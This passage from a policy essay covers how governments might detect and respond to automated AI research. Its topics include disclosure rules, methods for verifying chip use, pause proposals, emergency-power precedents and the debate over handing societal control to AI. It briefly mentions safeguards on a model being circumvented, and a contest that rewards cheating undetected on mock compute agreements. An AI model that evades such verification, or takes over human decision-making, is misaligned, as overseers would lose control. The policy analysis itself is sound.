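- how quickly models are improving, and how much of that comes from better algorithms, data or more computing power;
- how a company divides its chips between training, experiments and customers.

No single figure would be enough. The share of AI-designed experiments could rise steadily without progress speeding up, and a new model could do much better on benchmarks than in real work. In August 2026 Anthropic's own tests suggested that capabilities had begun improving faster, while IFP found no recent speed-up in Epoch AI's independent tests. A company that had just crossed a threshold could have cited Epoch's results in its defense.

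IFP doesn't want a law that makes companies disclose these figures. It hopes employees and industry groups will persuade companies to publish them voluntarily, and would limit legal duties to matters such as risk management, incidents and whistleblowers. This weakens the if-then rule, because a company approaching a threshold would have the strongest reason to stop publishing just when officials most needed the figures.

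Two bills in Congress would partly close this gap. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require companies to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, much as California's SB 53 does at state level. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would require a report when an internal model has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. The "unprompted" condition could exclude most of the important cases, because companies generally tell their models to do AI research.

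Inspectors inside the companies could see what reports leave out. Amodei wants every frontier developer to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in some banks. Khanna would also put independent auditors in every company, but they would report directly to the new agency. Reporting to an agency matters because Anthropic redacted, from what the public saw, most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An agency with its own auditors could read everything and still keep trade secrets confidential.

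### Checking the chips

Inside the United States, the threat of prosecution may be enough to make companies comply. Between countries it isn't, and each government would want to check what the other's data centers were doing without handing over its own secrets. IFP describes four approaches:

- Meters in a data center record limited signals, such as power use, from which an inspector infers what kind of work the chips are doing.
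- Secure hardware inside the chips supports claims about their use without revealing the underlying data.
- An automated system reruns a small sample of the work to see whether it matches what the operator declared.
- An AI inspector that both sides trust reads the sensitive records, reports only whether the operator broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

Meters can probably distinguish training a large model from running one. They would be much less useful for detecting automated AI research, because a model designing experiments may put much the same load on a chip as one answering customers. Telling the two apart would probably require one of the more intrusive methods.

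None of the four is ready to use. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of checking AI agreements. They also lack equipment, since a single rack of advanced chips can cost more than $3 million. IFP proposes a consortium of government and industry to build test sites and a pilot data center whose work outsiders can check. It would also run a contest in which teams make mock agreements about how to use small clusters of chips. They would win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. The contest seems a sensible way to find weaknesses in the equipment before a real agreement depends on it.

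Even perfect meters could only check data centers inspectors knew about. Intelligence agencies would have to use satellites, infrared sensors and records of chip sales to look for hidden ones. Until more precise tools exist, a government that wanted a reliable agreement would have to demand large-scale inspections or shut data centers down. IFP therefore warns that pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing".

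### Whether rivals would stop too

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a declaration of September 21, shows how little many governments can agree on at present. Signers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release and for sharing reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could help verify compliance and respond by convening states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

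The countries with the leading AI companies did not sign, so the signers have little direct control over frontier research. The Netherlands is a partial exception because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips.

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international deal to slow down, such as Plan A from the group's *AI 2040*. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the lead. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first.

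Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. Lifland thinks it needs many years of slower progress, which is longer than any American lead could last, so an agreement with China becomes essential. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help greatly. IFP puts Chinese and open-weight models about eight months behind the frontier, and other estimates are shorter. On Lifland's figures, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a quarter and roughly 60% of an eight-month lead. Amodei's extra year would use up all of it unless Chinese progress also slowed. That might happen to some extent if Chinese companies depend on copying the outputs of American models.

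Amodei and IFP would therefore keep or tighten restrictions on selling chips to China while seeking its cooperation. Tighter controls could give the United States more time and something to bargain with, but they could also make agreement harder, as the Baruch Plan did by asking the Soviet Union to stop just short of catching up. Casar reports hearing a similar reluctance at home from people in the technology industry, who oppose any compulsory pause there without an international deal.

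The two governments are discussing AI, but not limits as strict as these. President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. The same week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won the race for superintelligence would win overall. Khanna wanted an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. Because the hotline would only cover incidents, a country would not use it to report that its AI research was speeding up.

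## Faster government and its costs

Limits on AI developers would achieve little unless the officials enforcing them understood the technology and could act in time. A second set of proposals would therefore change governments themselves. The best precedent comes from medicine, where Congress gave an agency an emergency power 16 years before that power's most important use.

### The law behind the COVID-19 vaccines

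After someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001, officials worried that they had no quick way to release an unapproved drug or vaccine during an attack. The Project BioShield Act gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to do so. Congress passed it almost unanimously in July 2004, about 18 months after President Bush proposed it. The health secretary must first declare that an emergency justifies using the power. The FDA may then authorize a product if it is reasonable to believe the product may work, its benefits outweigh its risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available. Ordinary approval requires much stronger evidence.

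Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on January 11, 2020. The FDA authorized the first vaccine for emergency use eleven months later, on December 11, three weeks after Pfizer and BioNTech applied. Full approval took until August 2021, so emergency authorization made the vaccine available about eight months sooner, though the FDA might have sped up the ordinary process without that option. Years of research on related viruses and billions of dollars in advance orders also helped.

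The same law worked less well earlier in the year.

| Product | Emergency authorization | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The federal government's coronavirus test | February 4, 2020 | Many of the first kits didn't work |
| Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug | March 28, 2020 | FDA revoked it in June because the drug probably didn't help |
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | December 11, 2020 | Full approval in August 2021 |

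The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine on thin evidence after President Trump promoted it. For the vaccines, the agency insisted on large trials and about two months of safety data, despite White House objections. The statute allowed both decisions, so the results depended heavily on whether the FDA's staff could resist political pressure.

The emergency declaration also slowed testing. Hospital and university laboratories could normally use tests they had designed with little federal oversight, but after the declaration they needed FDA authorization. The agency relaxed this rule on February 29, after the virus had been spreading largely undetected for weeks.

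Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University estimated in May 2020 how many deaths the wider delay had caused. In their model, if Americans had begun the same social distancing one week earlier in March, about 36,000 fewer people would have died by May 3, a 55% reduction. Starting two weeks earlier would have prevented 83% of the deaths. The model assumes that people would have complied just as readily on March 1, which is doubtful because the country then had fewer than 100 confirmed cases.

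A short delay did so much damage because infections were doubling roughly every three days, or between four and five times in two weeks. AI software efficiency has recently taken about 4.5 months to double, and two weeks is only a tenth of that. Governments would therefore have more time at the start of an intelligence explosion than they had in March 2020. But most data on automated AI research are not public, whereas Covid case counts were published, though incomplete.

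### Capacity now, rules later

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose preparing in a similar way for AI. They start from four assumptions:

1. Within ten years, AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
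4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

They conclude that governments should hold off on strict rules but spend almost without limit on preparing to write good ones. They think a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted is still worth its cost, provided it doesn't hold back innovation.

Most of their proposals concern information and staff. Companies would report to a federal agency, and auditors would later check the reports. The burden could be small, since a rule proposed under President Biden and later dropped would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Governments would also pay AI experts more, hire them faster, and keep a reserve corps of outside specialists for emergencies. Winter and Bullock report that Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much government money as its American counterpart.

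They also want agencies, rather than legislatures, to define which models a law covers. California's vetoed SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. An agency could have lowered the $100 million threshold quickly, but California would have needed a new law to change it.

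The fourth assumption creates a problem for the plan. If institutions take years to build and companies may automate most of their research in 2027, an agency that begins hiring now could be ready too late. That is a reason to start at once, but it also weakens the case for leaving the rules until later. The plan also adds less power than BioShield did. Winter and Bullock favor pre-set triggers but deliberately leave out broader emergency powers. Officials might detect an intelligence explosion early and still have to wait for a law, unless Congress had already created such triggers.

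### What the money would buy

IFP wants Congress to give CAISI, the federal AI testing center, 184 staff and at least $84 million a year. The America First Policy Institute has suggested $50 million to $100 million. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in September, more than 350 times IFP's figure.

IFP thinks CAISI's independence and access matter more than its size. The center would report directly to a senior White House or cabinet official and place some of its staff inside the frontier developers. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) also calls for the government to require embedded reviewers right away. Someone who attends a company's meetings could notice an acceleration months before it appeared in a quarterly summary.

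The risk is that inspectors start to think like the people they inspect, or hope to work for them. Bank regulators have had this problem. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its examiners were often too deferential to the banks. Rotating inspectors between companies would help, though few people have the skills and each new inspector would need time to learn how a company works.

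IFP also wants officials and companies to rehearse the "day after" AI capabilities begin to grow explosively. War games can expose problems such as two agencies each expecting the other to act, but someone then has to fix them. In 2019 the US health department led Crimson Contagion, an exercise simulating a flu pandemic that began in China. It revealed shortages of medical supplies and confusion over which agency was in charge. Both problems recurred a few months later with COVID-19.

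### A committee for AI

Several members of Congress have proposed a special committee on AI because the subject now falls under many committees. In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján asked for a bipartisan select committee in the Senate (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In November, Senator Hickenlooper (2026) suggested one to help the Senate "keep pace" and raised the possibility of banning recursive self-improvement. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate's Democrats, wants a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, makes the case for a joint committee in terms of automated AI research.

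On December 7 Senator Slotkin (2026) compared the idea to what Congress did for nuclear energy in the 1940s. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which the 1946 act created, could send bills to both chambers, a rare power for a joint committee. Its members developed expertise over the years, but they also became enthusiastic promoters of the nuclear power they oversaw, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977. Members of an AI committee could likewise become promoters of the industry they oversee if they depended on secret briefings from a few companies.

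A joint committee would shorten only part of the process. It could avoid duplicate hearings and give both chambers the same facts, but each chamber would still have to pass the bill and the president would have to sign it. Bipartisan support could also be hard to keep, because Hickenlooper recommended his committee partly as a way to make Democrats the party that Americans trust on AI.

Baird would instead create a commission of public officials and private experts, like the one that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. That commission reported in July 2004, nearly three years after the attacks, so a similar one would have to work much faster. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026), in *The American Prospect*, proposes an easier step, which is to revive the in-house technology think tank that Congress stopped funding in 1995. Congress never repealed the law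 that created the office, so an appropriation would be enough to bring it back.

### What governments have delivered

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a useful test of how much a motivated government can finish in a year. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked the plan's 103 recommendations against public evidence as of August 27.

| Status | Recommendations |
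|---|---|
| Completed | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

Even "completed" mostly means that an agency produced what the plan called for, such as guidance or a new program. For example, CAISI has published tests of several Chinese models, but there is no public evidence of how other agencies use the results. The Wilson Center found that agencies did best when they could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, and worse when it required construction, money from Congress or agreement with companies. Agencies may have finished some of the 33 unverifiable items in secret. The plan was also written to speed up AI development, so neither the president nor the industry had much reason to obstruct it. Measures that restrained companies would probably go more slowly.

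The administration did act quickly where it already had the legal power. In June, after Anthropic's partners reported ways around the safeguards on its newest model, officials used export controls to temporarily restrict foreigners' access to it. Export controls had failed to contain encryption software in the 1990s, but they are easier to enforce on a model that one company runs on its own servers.

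### The case for waiting

Dean Ball was the lead writer of the Action Plan and now works for OpenAI. In September 2025, before joining the company, he argued in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin that regulation should come late. He took this position even though he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%.

Ball's main worry was that early rules are hard to undo. Strict limits on open models, for example, might protect a few companies that later became too powerful, when competition from open models could have kept them in check. Industries threatened by AI would also try to use a new regulator to protect their jobs. Ball thinks democratic governments are supposed to react to problems their citizens have noticed, and that imposing a prediction on millions of people requires more confidence than betting on it privately. He made exceptions for well-understood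 dangers, such as engineered diseases and cyberattacks, and for transparency and whistleblower protections, which would help in almost any future.

The EU's experience partly supports this view, since its first draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 US law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Ball has also changed his mind in response to evidence. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its milder successor, SB 53, after reasoning models impressed him.

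Waiting works when people can see a problem forming and still have time to respond. Neither condition held in February 2020, and both may be missing if AI development accelerates inside a company. Ball's position therefore depends on the transparency rules he accepts, but the existing rules reveal little about automated AI research. Ball, Winter and Bullock agree on more than their reputations suggest, because all three would collect information first and regulate later. It is harder to decide how much power to grant officials before anyone is sure they will need it.

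### Using AI to govern

Governments could also speed up by using AI themselves. Lizka Vaintrob's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, argues that a government that adopts AI much more slowly than companies do may become unable to oversee them. It might then adopt AI in a rush during a crisis, with few safeguards.

While drafting the Action Plan, Ball asked AI models to list every legal power the government had on a given subject, which he said they did very well. He also told Wiblin that young government staff routinely used AI on their personal accounts, partly because records laws could make their official chats public. AI saves them time, but using personal accounts hides this from the public and probably from their managers. Ball found the models of 2025 useful for standard clauses but unreliable when asked to write a whole statute. Models have improved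 greatly since then, so whether anyone checks the draft may now matter more than the model's drafting ability.

Faster analysis does little if officials are still slow to act on it. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a system that helped a tax department detect fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that firms it had flagged did not exist, but the department acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up.

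Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency automates the action as well. From 2015 the government used software to compare welfare payments with tax records and demand money back from people who appeared to have been overpaid. Staff had previously checked such cases by hand. The software often calculated debts as if people had earned the same amount every fortnight, which was wrong for anyone with irregular work. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The scheme ran for four years even though the calculation was simple enough for a person to check. Officials would find it much harder to catch a mistake in the reasoning of a modern AI system, particularly one with more expertise in the subject than they had.

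Bullock and colleagues fear that AI could either let a state monitor and control its citizens far more closely or strengthen private groups so much that the state loses its authority. A government that stayed slow to avoid the first danger would make the second more likely.

### Who gains when government speeds up

In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political theorist William Scheuerman argued that in traditional liberal thought, legislatures make general rules for the future, courts judge past events, and executives deal with the present. When society speeds up, detailed statutes become outdated sooner, so legislatures pass vague ones and leave the real decisions to the executive. Scheuerman doesn't think this is inevitable, but each step seems reasonable on its own, which makes the trend hard to stop.

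American AI policy in 2026 fits the pattern well. The June order, the September accord and its task force all came from the White House, while Congress passed nothing comparable. Many proposals for faster government would continue this pattern, since an agency that can revise its own definitions makes choices that legislators used to make. But legislatures sometimes move quickly too, as the European Parliament did with the Digital Omnibus.

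Emergency powers also tend to outlast emergencies. Robert Higgs, an economic historian, called this a ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). Government expands in a crisis and shrinks afterward, but rarely to its former size. In 1943 Congress made employers withhold income tax from wages to help pay for the war, and they still do. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force 45 years later. Higgs's account doesn't show how much government would have grown without the crises, and some powers do end, as most wartime price controls did in 1946. But AI could produce one emergency after another. Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, expects urgent problems to overlap and governments to write much of their AI policy while dealing with them.

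An officeholder can also abuse an emergency power while the emergency lasts. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their plan because a government might use them to entrench itself or attack its political enemies. Their example is the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic. They wrote in April that the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the company for legal positions it had taken in contract talks. Yet in a real emergency, officials might need to do the same things, such as forcing a company to change a model.

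An expiry date is probably the simplest protection. Carter's emergency has lasted because a president can renew it every year and Congress must act to end it. If an order halting an AI model expired after a few weeks, officials could still act immediately, but they would have to persuade Congress or a court to extend it.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

If human institutions remain too slow, some people may prefer to let AI make the decisions. AI industry leaders argued about this publicly in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once that is safe. Mills also quoted Dario Amodei's earlier remark that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over".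 The usual comparison is with self-driving cars, because if they crash less often than people do, it is hard to defend letting people drive.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", even if another arrangement would be more efficient. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing can reasonably be read as supporting a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit.

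Rival executives disagreed, at least in public. Meta's Alexandr Wang opposed a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman called the idea terrible. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, goes further and supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of adopting such phrases without changing what they build. All these companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision, which may matter more than their statements.

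According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball told an audience at Harvard that the industry largely expects AI to take increasing control of companies and governing bodies, because people think this is inevitable rather than good. If legislators also came to see it as inevitable, they would have little reason to build institutions that could prevent it.

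Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is sensible but would be hard to apply inside a government, because much of governing consists of tasks. If an AI system chooses which companies to inspect, summarizes the evidence and drafts the order, it has only completed tasks, but the official who signs the order may have decided very little.
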